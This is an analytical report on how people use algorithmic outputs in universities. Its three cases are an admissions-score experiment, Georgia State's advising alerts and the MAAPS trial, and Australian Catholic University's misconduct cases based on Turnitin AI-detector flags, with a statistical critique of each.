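Lee and colleagues' analysis of disagreements by size seems to reverse the sign of the effect in the rows where Model 1 gave the higher score. Among the 1,099 applicants whom Model 1 scored three deciles higher, for example, the university admitted 5.31% of those shown with the higher score and 1.57% of those shown with the lower one. By the paper's own formula that is an effect of +3.74 points, but the table gives −3.74. The same reversal affects the analysis of high-scoring applicants but not the main estimate of 0.42. Lee and colleagues reasoned that if officers were following the score, a gap of four deciles should matter more than a gap of one, and they treat the lack of a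 pattern in their reported effects, which switch between positive and negative, as evidence against any real influence.

With the signs corrected and both directions combined, showing officers the higher score changed the admission rate by −0.5 percentage points for a gap of one decile, +1.3 for two, +2.4 for three, +0.4 for four, −4.3 for five and +1.2 for six. Across gaps of two to six deciles, about 4.2% of applicants were admitted when officers saw the higher score and 3.1% when they saw the lower, a difference of 1.1 points (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 1.9).

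This is weak evidence. The one-decile gaps were left out only after the results were known, and a cut-off chosen that way will often produce something that looks significant. The results for five-decile gaps are also very odd. Only one of the 230 applicants with the higher score on display was admitted, compared with 11 of the 232 with the lower score on display. It is hard to see why officers would lean so strongly against a score only when it was far too generous, so chance probably played a large part. Still, the corrected figures weaken the paper's argument that the effects have no consistent direction. The overall average also includes many cases where the two scores were, say, 6 and 7, a difference few people would expect to sway anyone. A second admissions cycle, with a plan to concentrate on the larger gaps, would show whether the pattern is real.

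### A score against no score

Every officer in the experiment saw a score, so the results do not show how they would have decided without one. The scores could have made them more cautious in general, or less attentive to essays, and the two groups would still have looked alike.

*Admitting Students in Context* (Bastedo, Bell and colleagues, 2022) is the nearest comparison. Admissions officers at eight selective American universities reread about 18,000 applications from earlier years, some of them with a dashboard of facts about the applicant's school and neighbourhood. Among other things, the dashboard showed how hard the applicant's surroundings were and how her SAT score compared with those of other students at her school, but it did not predict who would get in.

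On average, the dashboard did not make officers more favourable to disadvantaged applicants. Among applicants from schools that the university seldom dealt with, it made officers more favourable to those who had outscored their schoolmates, adding about two percentage points to the probability of admission for every 100 SAT points. There was also weak evidence that it helped disadvantaged applicants at universities with a more holistic approach, which judge the whole person in context and rely less on a formula.

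The same experiment shows how a comparison within one office can mislead. Before they started, officers had a short orientation that stressed the importance of an applicant's circumstances. They then gave those circumstances more weight than the original readers had, even in files without the dashboard. Anyone who only compared files with the dashboard to files without it would have missed this change. Working with scores every day might similarly change how officers read all their files. However, the officers in the experiment were rereading old applications and didn't have to find financial aid for the students they recommended.

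Evidence from live admissions suggests a larger effect. In Brookings' *Can better information on applicants backgrounds increase socioeconomic diversity at selective colleges*, another research team describes its study of whether applicants' chances changed after colleges gained access to Landscape, a later version of the dashboard. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Contextualize application information to enable comparisons on unequal educational opportunity* reports that, across 43 institutions, applicants from the most under-resourced schools and neighbourhoods became five percentage points more likely to get in. The colleges had joined a pilot programme, so some may already have wanted to admit more of these students, and the new information may not account for the whole increase.

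### Reading order and shared errors

Scores can also influence admissions by changing the order in which officers read files. At this university, a high score could move a file forward in the queue. Lee, Harvey and colleagues argue, after talking to the admissions office, that officers add good candidates to the class as they find them, so the class may be full before they reach equally good candidates further down. They assumed this in their model and didn't measure it. If officers in the 2022 experiment sorted files by the displayed score, the 0.42 points include any effect of reading order, but the study can't separate that from the effect of seeing the score while reading.

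The researchers also did not measure how carefully officers read each file, which can matter more than the order. The published version of the resampling study, *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, describes GRADE, a tool for graduate admissions at the University of Texas at Austin. Reviewers were supposed only to validate applicants with very high or very low scores, and to spend most of their time on those with scores in between. Applicants whom GRADE wrongly scored very high or very low therefore got the least human attention. The university abandoned the tool in 2020 amid concerns that it reinforced past bias.

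The experiment's largest gap is that it cannot detect errors that both models made. Both learned from the same university's past decisions, and neither could use recommendation letters. Suppose an applicant's main strength is a research project described only in her teacher's letter, and both models give her a 3. Her file will show a 3 whichever model's score is randomly chosen. If the officer defers to that score and rejects her, the experiment records nothing unusual. The same is true of any group the university undervalued in the past, since both models would learn to undervalue it too.

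The study measures something narrower than automation bias because the admissions officers, unlike the Greek teachers, had no correct answer to find, and nobody could say that either score was wrong. The results show that officers' decisions did not depend much on which model the university used, but they are little evidence of whether officers would notice a bad score.

### Discounting the score or ignoring it

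Lee and colleagues suggest several reasons why the displayed score made so little difference. The university presented it as a rough guide for allocating attention and set no minimum score. The officers were experienced, accountable for their decisions and able to check the score against essays, letters and a school's circumstances. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not vary any of these conditions and acknowledge that they can't tell which ones mattered.

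Another possibility is that the officers hardly looked at the score. Lee and colleagues accept that their design can't distinguish indifference from skilled use. Applicants with higher displayed scores got in much more often, and they take this to show that the scores influenced the decisions. That doesn't follow, because the researchers had trained both models to predict the university's decisions, so the scores would have matched those decisions fairly well even if no officer had looked at them.

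I would lean towards the simpler explanation if the choice were only between these two, but a third fits the dashboard results better.

Officers may respond to information when it is new to them. The dashboard had its clearest effect for schools they did not know. But a score mostly condenses a file they are about to read anyway, and it leaves out the letters. An officer who reads the whole file and then gives the score little weight is being sensible, not showing algorithm aversion.

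The explanation matters if conditions change. If officers discount the score because they have read the whole file, they may begin to depend on it once they have less time per application. If they ignore it out of habit, their successors may still use it. A university could investigate this without building a second model. It could leave the score off a random sample of files, or ask officers to record a rating before and after seeing the score.

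The result applies most directly to other selective universities where experienced staff read each file in full and treat the score as background. It applies less well to an office like Edith Cowan's, where the software returns a recommendation on the application, or to Virginia Tech, where an AI score that differs from a human reader's triggers another reading. In those offices the output is part of the procedure, so staff can't simply disregard it.

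## Advisers who act on risk alerts at Georgia State University

An adviser who gets a warning about a student can ask the student about it, whereas an admissions officer can check a score only against the applicant's file. Advisers at Georgia State University, a public university in Atlanta, have worked with such warnings since 2012. Software identifies students who may not be on track to graduate, and an adviser decides what to do about each one. In a randomised trial, a more intensive form of this advising raised Georgia State's graduation rate by an estimated seven percentage points, but it had no effect across the 11 participating universities. The Georgia State advisers' notes show that they used facts that were in no database, though how often they did so is much less certain than the published estimate of two-thirds suggests.

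### From a failed quiz to a phone call

The system is called Graduation and Progression Success, or GPS. According to Georgia State University's *Advisement GPS* (2014), its more than 700 alerts are based on more than two million grades earned by past and present students. Each alert is tied to something a student does that puts graduation at significant risk. Some alerts apply to everyone and others only to particular majors. AGB (2019), an association of university governing boards, counted 800 indicators and reported that the software updated grades and records every night and sent notifications to advisers. A failed quiz or a late financial aid form can set off an alert, according to the National Institute for Student Success' *How Georgia State Stopped Students From Slipping Through The Cracks*.

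Timothy Renick, who directs that institute at Georgia State, describes the current arrangement in The EDU Ledger's *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble, Who Is Responsible for What* (July 2026). "AI never responds to alerts," he says. Each of the more than 100,000 alerts a year goes first to the student's own adviser, who may phone, arrange a meeting, send a text or just send a routine email. A human is fully in the loop, because the student hears nothing until the adviser acts. In the quieter weeks of term, advisers also run "campaigns", in which they work through the students most likely to run out of financial aid before they finish.

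The risk scores use majors, credit hours, grades, academic progress and eligibility for financial aid. Renick says they leave out race, ethnicity, mental health, economic background, postcodes and behaviour on campus, and that the university never uses them to keep a student out of a competitive major. But eligibility for some aid depends on family income, so the scores do not entirely exclude economic background.

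A wrong alert does less damage here than a wrong mark or a wrong refusal. If an adviser phones a student who turns out to be fine, the commission error wastes a few minutes. Omission errors are more serious, because advisers may not call a student the system fails to flag.

### A trial of advising with alerts in both groups

The trial, known as MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success), began in 2016 with more than 10,000 students who had low incomes or were the first in their families to attend university. Half the students received a dedicated adviser, usually responsible for no more than 150 students, who regularly reviewed their degree plans, received early alerts and contacted them without waiting to be asked. The other half received their university's ordinary advising. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* is the independent evaluation of the trial.

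These are the results after six years. "Persisted" means that a student had graduated or was still enrolled at least half time, at any institution.

| | Graduated, ordinary advising | Graduated, MAAPS | p | Persisted, ordinary advising | Persisted, MAAPS | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 universities | 70% | 70% | 0.692 | 77% | 76% | 0.113 |
| Georgia State | 61% | 68% | 0.018 | 72% | 77% | 0.122 |
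| University of California, Riverside | 78% | 77% | 0.722 | 85% | 80% | 0.060 |

The estimated effect on graduation at Georgia State had a standard error of three percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about one point to 13. Multiple comparisons also make the result less certain. The evaluators tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant. If the programme had no effect anywhere, about two of those 22 tests would still have been significant by chance. Two were significant, one showing a benefit at Georgia State and the other showing harm at Riverside.

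But Georgia State had designed the programme, already had a central advising office, and kept the programme going after the other 10 universities stopped in 2019. (The evaluation mostly gives 2022 as the end date there, but one passage gives spring 2020.) These are good reasons to expect a better result at Georgia State, and a real effect there seems more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain.

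Even a real effect would be weak evidence about the alerts, because Georgia State's control group also had advisers who used data and contacted students proactively, though less intensively. The trial therefore compared two amounts of advising, and smaller caseloads could account for the whole difference.

At the other universities, the programme often didn't work as planned. Nine of them gave students a MAAPS adviser on top of their usual advising, and many students preferred the adviser they already had. Some had no working alert system at first, or had one that made advisers search for the warnings themselves. Six lost advisers or other project staff by the end of the second year, which pushed caseloads well above 150. Ithaka S+R say these problems are a likely reason for the null result. They may be right, but the programme is also hard to copy if ten large universities couldn't make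 it work.

The gain at Georgia State was concentrated among Black students, whose graduation rate rose from 55% to 70%, while the rate for other students rose from 68% to 69%. Black students averaged 23.3 advising contacts over four years, compared with 21.2 for other students. The evaluators suggest that Black students benefited partly because they received more advising, but this difference seems too small to explain much of the gap in gains.

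In the 2019 survey of all 11 universities, students with a dedicated adviser rated their satisfaction with advising at 4.1 on average, compared with 3.7 in the control group, though fewer than 8% of students answered.

### What the advisers knew

MAAPS advisers logged their meetings, and Ithaka S+R used the logs to compare how much advising different groups of students received. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, used the same logs to study what advisers add to an algorithm. Their data cover 1,037 Georgia State students, 520 of whom had a MAAPS adviser. Five advisers, with three working at any one time, recorded 5,269 meetings with those students. For each meeting, they ticked the kinds of advice they had given on a list of 20, and they added written comments 1,888 times.

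The researchers begin with a student who tells an adviser that a medical condition prevents long walks. The adviser builds a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student gets high grades. The researchers call such advice "expertly targeted" if it meets three criteria. It must have improved the result, the adviser must have based it on information the software lacked, and it must have helped this student more than it would have helped someone without the condition. If a compact timetable raised everyone's grades equally, the adviser's knowledge of the condition would have added nothing.

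They then prove that records of students' data, the advice they received and their results can never establish all three conditions. Suppose students whom advisers warn about their progress later do worse than similar students who got no warning. The warnings may have discouraged them, or the advisers may have known that these students were already in trouble. Both explanations can produce exactly the same records, so we have to look at the advisers' reasons to tell them apart.

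The comments contain reasons of this kind. One student was uncomfortable in a mathematics course and wanted to take it in the summer instead. The adviser agreed to a withdrawal, noting that the student had already completed two summer classes. Another student wanted a "break" from mathematics but was short of credits for the autumn, and the adviser pressed them to take the course. Other notes mention a student with no permanent home, one who planned to transfer to Georgia Tech and needed to find out which credits would count, and one who was at university mainly because their father wanted it.

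These facts shaped what advisers recommended more than whom they contacted. In 157 comments, advisers gave a reason for telling a student to book an appointment, and 109 of those comments mentioned low engagement, which usually meant that the student had missed an appointment or never made one. An ordinary booking system could detect that. Only five of the reasons concerned personal circumstances. Students initiated fewer than 4% of interactions, by Ithaka S+R's count, so nearly all of this information came out because someone else had prompted a conversation.

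### Two-thirds of the advice

Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted" using context that an algorithm lacked. To test this, they paired students who looked nearly identical in the data collected at enrolment, such as school grades, test scores and family finances. They randomly swapped the advice within each pair and repeated this 1,000 times. Swapping should make no systematic difference if a kind of advice had no link to results beyond what the enrolment data explain. A kind of advice passed the test if the real records linked it to results more closely than almost all the shuffled versions did.

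Five of the 20 kinds passed. The last column gives the p-value after the researchers removed students assigned to one adviser (Adviser 1), whose logs were inconsistent.

| Kind of advice | Times given | Students who received it were | p | p without Adviser 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing or reviewing a degree plan | 1,810 | more likely to have high grades | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Recommending a schedule | 1,601 | more likely to return next term | 0.040 | 0.160 |
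| Telling the student to book an appointment | 1,035 | less likely to have high grades | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Warning about progress towards the degree | 666 | less likely to have high grades | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Correcting a schedule | 503 | less likely to have high grades | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Together, the kinds of advice that passed account for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, or 67%. This figure does not measure how often advisers used hidden context in individual decisions, and the researchers say that passing is necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

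A more basic weakness of the estimate is that the pairs were matched only on enrolment data, whereas GPS updates students' grades every night. Two students who looked the same on arrival could have very different grades two years later, and an adviser who called in the one with failing grades may just have been responding to an alert. An adviser who followed every alert without thinking could pass this test. The researchers had no access to the risk scores, and they left out data that changed from term to term because the test can't handle it. The two-thirds figure therefore can't be used to distinguish advisers' own knowledge from information the software already had, or good judgment from automation bias.

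The two most common kinds of advice were also largely routine. Advisers recommended a schedule to most students by default, and the only reason they gave was that the student had asked. A student who asks about next term's classes probably intends to come back. This result also disappears without Adviser 1's students, although the paper reports that leaving them out changed nothing. The other kind of advice, reviewing degree plans, was a standard part of the programme. Without these two kinds, the share falls from 67% to 26%.

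That lower figure could underrate the advisers, because a routine schedule can still reflect what an adviser knows about a student. The researchers found 81 comments in which it clearly did. The test is also poor at detecting rare advice, such as a referral to disability services, where personal knowledge may matter most. The comments are better evidence than either percentage. They show that advisers used information the software lacked, but not how often, because advisers explained few of their decisions. For example, they gave reasons for correcting a schedule in only 36 comments.

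### Knowledge or inconsistency

An auditor who saw only the data might think the two mathematics students were treated inconsistently, but the notes make the different advice look sensible. However, discretion also lets advisers differ for reasons unrelated to the student.

An earlier version of the study compares how three advisers worked, the only ones who left enough comments to compare. Advisers 1 and 2 kept mainly to courses and degree requirements. Adviser 3 asked more about students' feelings, motives and lives outside class, and the topics varied much more from one meeting to the next. Adviser 3's students also had the best estimated results, with a gain in graduation of about 11 percentage points in one statistical model.

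The differences between advisers were not statistically significant. With only three advisers, it is also impossible to separate the effect of a style from that of anything else about the adviser, including which students they happened to advise. The researchers call the evidence preliminary in that version. In the abstract published in November 2025, Schechtman and colleagues say only that one style "is associated with improved graduation rates", which is a stronger claim than the data allow.

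The advisers also differed in how often they mentioned the software in their notes. Adviser 1 commented on reviewing its output 495 times, Adviser 2 once and Adviser 3 four times. Most of Adviser 1's comments followed a standard template, so the high count may reflect only a note-taking habit. The other two may have used the alerts without recording it, or largely ignored them. Without the alerts themselves, nobody can tell whether any of the three showed automation bias or algorithm aversion.

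Discretion can also be biased. Schechtman and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky courts in which judges overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Bail decisions are very different from advising, but the finding warns against assuming that an override always adds knowledge. The evidence from Georgia State is fairly reassuring. Knowing a student's race did not help the researchers predict who would receive each of the five kinds of advice. Unlike Ithaka S+R, they found no significant differences between racial groups in the programme's effect on graduation after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, their sample could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 18 percentage points.

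### Students without an alert

The optimistic view of Georgia State's system, in which software finds the students and advisers understand them, depends on the software finding the right students. The EDU Ledger gives the example of a student who stops attending for fear that immigration officers will arrest a parent. A system that uses only academic and financial data would probably miss this case. Other universities' systems track attendance and how often students log in to course websites, which should catch some such students but also means monitoring everyone more closely.

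The alerts may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. The EDU Ledger reports research on community colleges that found that, with some models, Black students succeeded more often than white students with the same risk score. Georgia State's alerts could have this problem even though the university leaves race out of the data.

MAAPS had a safeguard against omission errors that did not depend on prediction. Advisers regularly reviewed degree plans and held scheduled meetings, so a student with no alert would still have had a chance to mention a problem. About 95% of the students met an adviser in person during the first year. The published results do not include the most useful figure, which is how many of the students who left had never triggered an alert. A university could estimate it by checking the records of everyone who dropped out, or by having advisers phone a random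 sample of students whom the software has not flagged.

Regular meetings require enough advisers. Georgia State cut its caseload from 700 students per adviser to 300, and the MAAPS group had about 150. Higher Ed Dive once put the university's enrolment at 25,000 undergraduates, so as a rough estimate, today's 100,000 alerts would average four per student each year. An adviser with 300 students would then receive about five alerts every working day, and one with 700 would receive about 12. The true numbers are lower if enrolment has grown. An adviser who receives five alerts a day has time for a few real conversations, but one who receives 12, on top of scheduled meetings, would probably send most students the routine email.

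For this reason, Schechtman and colleagues doubt that a university that buys this software to save money will get Georgia State's results. They also cite a study of Wisconsin's public schools, where risk scores had only small effects on students' success. The study covered schoolchildren, not university students, and the researchers did not know how staff had responded to the scores, but its results fit the view that predictions have little effect by themselves.

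### When the alert sends the message

Some suppliers now offer software that takes the first step without an adviser. EAB, whose platform Georgia State used to build its original system, sells an assistant that it says "launches the right next step autonomously". Other products message the student directly and suggest tutoring or a financial aid appointment. These products have an obvious appeal for an adviser with 400 students or more.

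Replacing an adviser's call with an automatic message mainly removes the student's side of the conversation. In one of the Georgia State notes, an adviser phoned a student who had missed an appointment and learned that a financial aid refund had gone to the wrong bank. An automatic reminder would have prompted the student to rebook, but the university would not have learned about the bank problem unless the student replied and someone read the reply. The two mathematics students could have received identical messages, and the advice would have been wrong for one of them.

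This loss is partly a matter of design, because conversational software could ask follow-up questions. Schechtman and colleagues accept that language models could gather some of the information, but think students may disclose sensitive matters only to someone they have a relationship with. However, The EDU Ledger notes that some students may type into a chat window at two in the morning what they would never tell a member of staff.

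The adviser also filters the alerts. Someone who can see that a failed quiz is the only blemish on a good record may send a friendly email or wait for the next meeting. If the software messages students directly, every student it wrongly flags learns that the university thinks she may fail. Schechtman and colleagues warn that students may find the "high-risk" label stigmatising, and a new student who already doubts that she belongs at university could take it badly.

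These objections are weaker when the problem is plain and the remedy is the same for everyone. Of the 65 comments in which advisers explained why they had told a student to deal with a financial issue, 52 concerned a block on registration, usually for an unpaid bill, which can be found without an adviser. Georgia State already handles some of these cases without a conversation. A programme monitors students' accounts and automatically awards up to $2,500 to clear a balance so that they can stay enrolled. Ithaka S+R evaluated these grants separately and concluded that they shortened the time students took to graduate.

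## Misconduct cases built on an AI detector

A wrong flag from an AI detector, software that estimates how much of a text a chatbot wrote, can start a misconduct case, whereas a wrong flag from Georgia State's software usually takes an adviser a few minutes on the phone. Australian Catholic University (ACU) handled a large number of these misconduct cases in 2024. It had told staff that a flag was not enough evidence to refer a student, but some appear to have relied on flags anyway. Students who had done nothing wrong waited months for the university to clear them.

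### From a percentage to a withheld transcript

Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism checker many universities use, added an AI detector in April 2023. ACU staff could see a percentage for each submission, with the suspect passages highlighted, but students could not. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report*, the percentage is the share of the prose that the software classifies as likely to be AI-generated. A score of 84% therefore does not mean an 84% chance that the student cheated. Since July 2024 Turnitin has hidden scores between 1% and 19%, because false positives are more common in that range.

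According to Australian Catholic University's *General Academic Integrity matters*, a lecturer who thought the evidence pointed to misconduct lodged a case in an online system. An academic integrity officer, usually an academic from the same school, reviewed it and, if they agreed, opened a full investigation and contacted the student. Penalties started with compulsory training or a lower mark. In extremely serious cases, the university could revoke a degree.

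In October 2025 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, published *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), which describes the case of Madeleine, a 22-year-old nursing student. She was on her final placement when she received an email from a generic university address with the subject "Academic Integrity Concern". It accused her of using AI on an assignment, and she had to explain in writing why she thought this might have happened. During the investigation her transcript read "results withheld". The university cleared her after six months. By then she had failed to get a graduate nursing position, and she is convinced that the incomplete transcript was part of the reason.

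A paramedic student told the ABC that the software had highlighted 84% of his essay. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. He supplied dozens of pages to show that he had written it himself. In emails the ABC saw, integrity officers asked students for handwritten and typed notes and for their internet search histories. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, said the university had since stopped doing this. She acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely and said the university regretted the impact on some students.

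On 12 March 2025, Australian Catholic University told staff in *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) that it would "pilot turning off" the detector five days later. According to *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, an article by the consultancy CAQA, the university's concerns included that the detector gave unreliable results, missed AI text and could not tell light AI assistance from full generation. Internal documents showed that the university had known of problems for more than a year.

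### What the 6,000 cases were

The internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Broadley called these figures "substantially overstated", but the ABC's report quotes no alternative total from her. She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and about half of all confirmed breaches involved AI.

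ACU's 6,000 referrals covered misconduct of every kind, and 90% concerned AI. One student could have several cases, and an officer could drop a case before contacting the student. If the university dismissed a quarter of the referrals, that makes about 1,500, some of which had nothing to do with AI. The Daily Perspective's *How Australian Universities' War on AI Cheating Became War on Trust* (2026) repeats the common but mistaken claim that ACU wrongly accused 6,000 students, and incorrectly adds that 90% of the cases were overturned or unsubstantiated.

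We also can't tell from the 1,500 figure how many students were innocent. Officers may have dismissed some cases because they couldn't prove them. Other cases ended in a finding of "poor academic practice", which the university does not count as a breach. ACU would not tell the ABC how many students it had wrongly accused.

The two sides' figures are also hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else, and those could have produced at most 600 confirmed breaches. AI accounted for about half of all confirmed breaches, so it too could have produced at most about 600, or 11% of the 5,400 AI referrals. This limit is approximate because an AI referral could also end in a different breach, such as plagiarism. On these numbers, more than half of all referrals ended in neither a breach nor a dismissal. Either very few AI accusations held up, or the 90%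 figure was too high, as Broadley says. ACU could settle the matter by publishing outcomes for each type of allegation.

### A second piece of evidence

Australian Catholic University had told staff in May 2023, in *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*, not to forward an allegation based on the detector alone. The university's May 2024 guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, repeated the rule and required additional evidence in every referral. Turnitin also tells universities not to use its detector as the sole basis for action against a student.

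Bergin concluded from emails and other documents that ACU had regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Broadley said that the university immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. Both claims could be partly true if some lecturers broke the rule and officers caught some of those cases. But if the paramedic student's account is accurate, that case was not dismissed immediately.

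Staff could also easily satisfy the rule without checking much. ACU's list of other signs of AI use included correct grammar, fewer typing errors, bland expression and a higher standard than the student's usual work. Most competent essays show at least one of these. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) warns, citing work by Bassett and colleagues, that staff who have seen a flag may look for such features to confirm it. These features are also not independent of the flag, because Turnitin's software looks for highly predictable language, and tidy, bland prose is predictable. The lecturer may therefore be counting the same evidence twice. An invented reference is much better evidence because anyone can check it, and it is a fault whether the student or an AI wrote it.

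A lecturer can't establish who wrote an essay by rereading it, whereas the Greek teachers who left wrong marks standing could have counted the right answers. The University of Sydney cites one study in which experienced teachers recognised 38% of AI-written texts, and another in which markers at a British university missed 94% of AI-written exam submissions. Both date from 2024, and chatbots have improved since. A reviewer who wants to correct a flag therefore needs information from outside the text, and most of it has to come from the student.

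### How often a flag is wrong

*Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same academic texts from before ChatGPT and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now helped write them.

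Some current detectors do much better. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two commercial detectors on applications to an American master's programme submitted before ChatGPT's release. On strict settings, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. International applicants were not wrongly flagged more often. However, GPTZero's error rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" texts and less confident results as flags.

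For its own detector, Turnitin reports a false-positive rate of 0.7%, measured on 800,000 papers from before 2019, and says that it catches 84.2% of AI-written documents. University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* gives both figures. Even if they are right, they don't tell a lecturer how likely it is that a particular flag is false. That also depends on how many students used AI:

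share of flags that are false = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pd]

Here p is the proportion of essays written by AI, f is the false-positive rate and d is the proportion of AI essays that the detector catches. The table applies the formula to 10,000 essays, each written entirely by a student or entirely by AI. It uses Turnitin's figure for d and two values for f, Turnitin's 0.7% and a higher rate of 5%.

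| Essays written by AI | Correct flags | False flags if f = 0.7% | Share of flags that are false | False flags if f = 5% | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 69 | 45% | 495 | 85% |
| 10% | 842 | 63 | 7% | 450 | 35% |
| 50% | 4,210 | 35 | 1% | 250 | 6% |

The same detector can thus be wrong in nearly half of its accusations or in one out of a hundred. Nobody knows which row was closest to ACU in 2024. *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (Kuykendall, 2023) reported that Turnitin had flagged 3.3% of 65 million papers as mostly AI-written. Turnitin's more recent figure for Australian university assignments that used AI is more than 50% (UTS, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, 2026). Both figures come from Turnitin's own detector, but AI use has clearly grown, and most papers that a good detector flags now probably do contain AI-written text.

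Even when a detector correctly flags an essay as AI-written, the student may not have broken any rule, because many assignments now allow AI. If lecturers had permitted it for a fifth of the AI-written essays in the table's last row, 842 of the correctly flagged essays would be by students who had broken no rule, far more than the 35 essays flagged by mistake at the lower error rate.

An honest student's risk of being falsely flagged also stays the same when more of her classmates cheat. At 0.7% per essay, a student who submits 24 essays during a degree has about a 16% chance of at least one false flag, if errors are random. They probably affect the same people repeatedly, those who write in a regular, formulaic way, so most students face a lower risk and some a much higher one. Even a small error rate can produce many false flags across a university. When Vanderbilt University switched off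 Turnitin's detector, it calculated in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it had submitted in 2022.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better software cannot remove this problem. Suppose a proportion π of students write so much like AI that the statistical distance between their texts and AI's is at most δ, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A detector that catches a proportion β of AI texts must then have an average false-positive rate of at least π(β − δ). If 10% of students write this way, δ is 0.05 and the detector catches 80% of AI texts, the minimum rate is 7.5%.

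The proof is sound, but Garland chose those values as an illustration. The low error rates Isley and colleagues measured suggest the overlap can be much smaller, at least among applicants writing carefully for a competitive programme. Garland's practical proposal is more useful than the example. Before using a detector, a university would test it on work its own students are known to have written, and report the errors separately by first language, degree and type of task.

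### Why a flag was hard to undo

Formally, ACU had a human in the loop, because a lecturer had to refer each case. But ACU began withholding Madeleine's results, the most damaging consequence for her, long before anyone had finished hearing her side.

Workload is part of the explanation, because a detector makes it very easy to suspect a student but doesn't reduce the work of finding out whether the suspicion is justified. ACU told one student that ten weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed" for issuing an infringement, and cited the volume of referrals and a lack of staff. A University of Melbourne tutor told the student magazine Farrago, for its article *The Algorithm on Trial*, that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while properly investigating an essay's authorship takes about two hours. At that rate, ACU's 6,000 cases would have needed 12,000 hours, or about seven people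 working full time for a year.

ACU also left students to prove their innocence. A university normally has to show that misconduct is more likely than not. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, says in its *Casework note* that students do not have to disprove an allegation. The OIA still advises universities to ask for notes and drafts, which can quickly clear an honest student. But a university goes wrong if it treats their absence as guilt, because someone who writes straight into a single file has little to show, and a dishonest student can have a chatbot produce a set of drafts.

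Mount Royal University's *Advisory* goes further and argues that a detector score can't meet the "more likely than not" standard. Turnitin's figures don't support this as a general rule, because on those figures a flag is more likely right than wrong once AI has written about 0.8% of the essays. A better objection is that nobody knows the detector's error rate for the accused student's writing. Even in the table's middle row, at the lower error rate, a university that punished every flagged student would be wrong about seven of every 100 it punished.

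The third problem was that students had hardly anyone to talk to. They told the ABC that the university ignored or dismissed their complaints, and that the staff they eventually met knew little about their degrees. At Melbourne, a student received an allegation four months after submitting an essay, based on inconsistent referencing and a detector score above 50%. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the only question was why the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The student was also told that the technology was unreliable. Melbourne dropped the allegation the following week. Its guidance allows staff to speak to a student before making an allegation, and doing so here might have avoided the case.

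Contact with staff doesn't help students if staff use it to pressure them. In Bergin's *Over a dozen unis are using AI to catch AI* (2025), another Melbourne student, Beth, said that the university twice offered her "an effective plea bargain". The first time, she accepted a loss of four marks because she was too scared to argue. The second time, the university wanted her to rewrite an essay, and she left her honours degree. The university would not comment on whether it encouraged students to admit wrongdoing. Settlements like the first also make detectors look more accurate than they are, because when an innocent student accepts a penalty, the false flag is recorded as upheld.

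Melbourne had the same gap between rule and practice as ACU. The student union's advocacy service said many allegations in 2023 rested solely on the detector's score. It also said staff training and new policies had improved matters in 2025, so a university can narrow the gap while keeping the software. Bergin found at least a dozen Australian universities using detectors, and some experts put the number closer to 30 of the country's 43.

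### What an accusation does to students

Researchers have little systematic evidence on how accused students feel, partly because misconduct cases are confidential. Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a formal investigation. Twenty-two had, and they completed a questionnaire about their depression, anxiety and stress at the time. More than half recalled extremely severe anxiety, a level found in about 2% of the general population. Half recalled severe or extremely severe depression. Only three of the 22 scored in the normal range on all three measures.

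With only 22 people, the percentages are very uncertain, and a true rate of extremely severe anxiety of 40% or 70% would also fit the result. The students were recalling a bad period, while the comparison group of more than 1,000 students came from an earlier study. The researchers are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause of the distress, but Student Voice AI's *Students recalled severe distress during misconduct proceedings* (2026) rightly cautions that a survey of this kind cannot prove it. The study also covered every type of misconduct and included students who had broken the rules, so it doesn't measure the effect of a false accusation by a detector.

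The students' comments about delay are more directly relevant. Curtis and White report that students were more distressed when procedures dragged on. One student moved back home because they could no longer function. That student's case took about six weeks, and Madeleine waited about four times as long.

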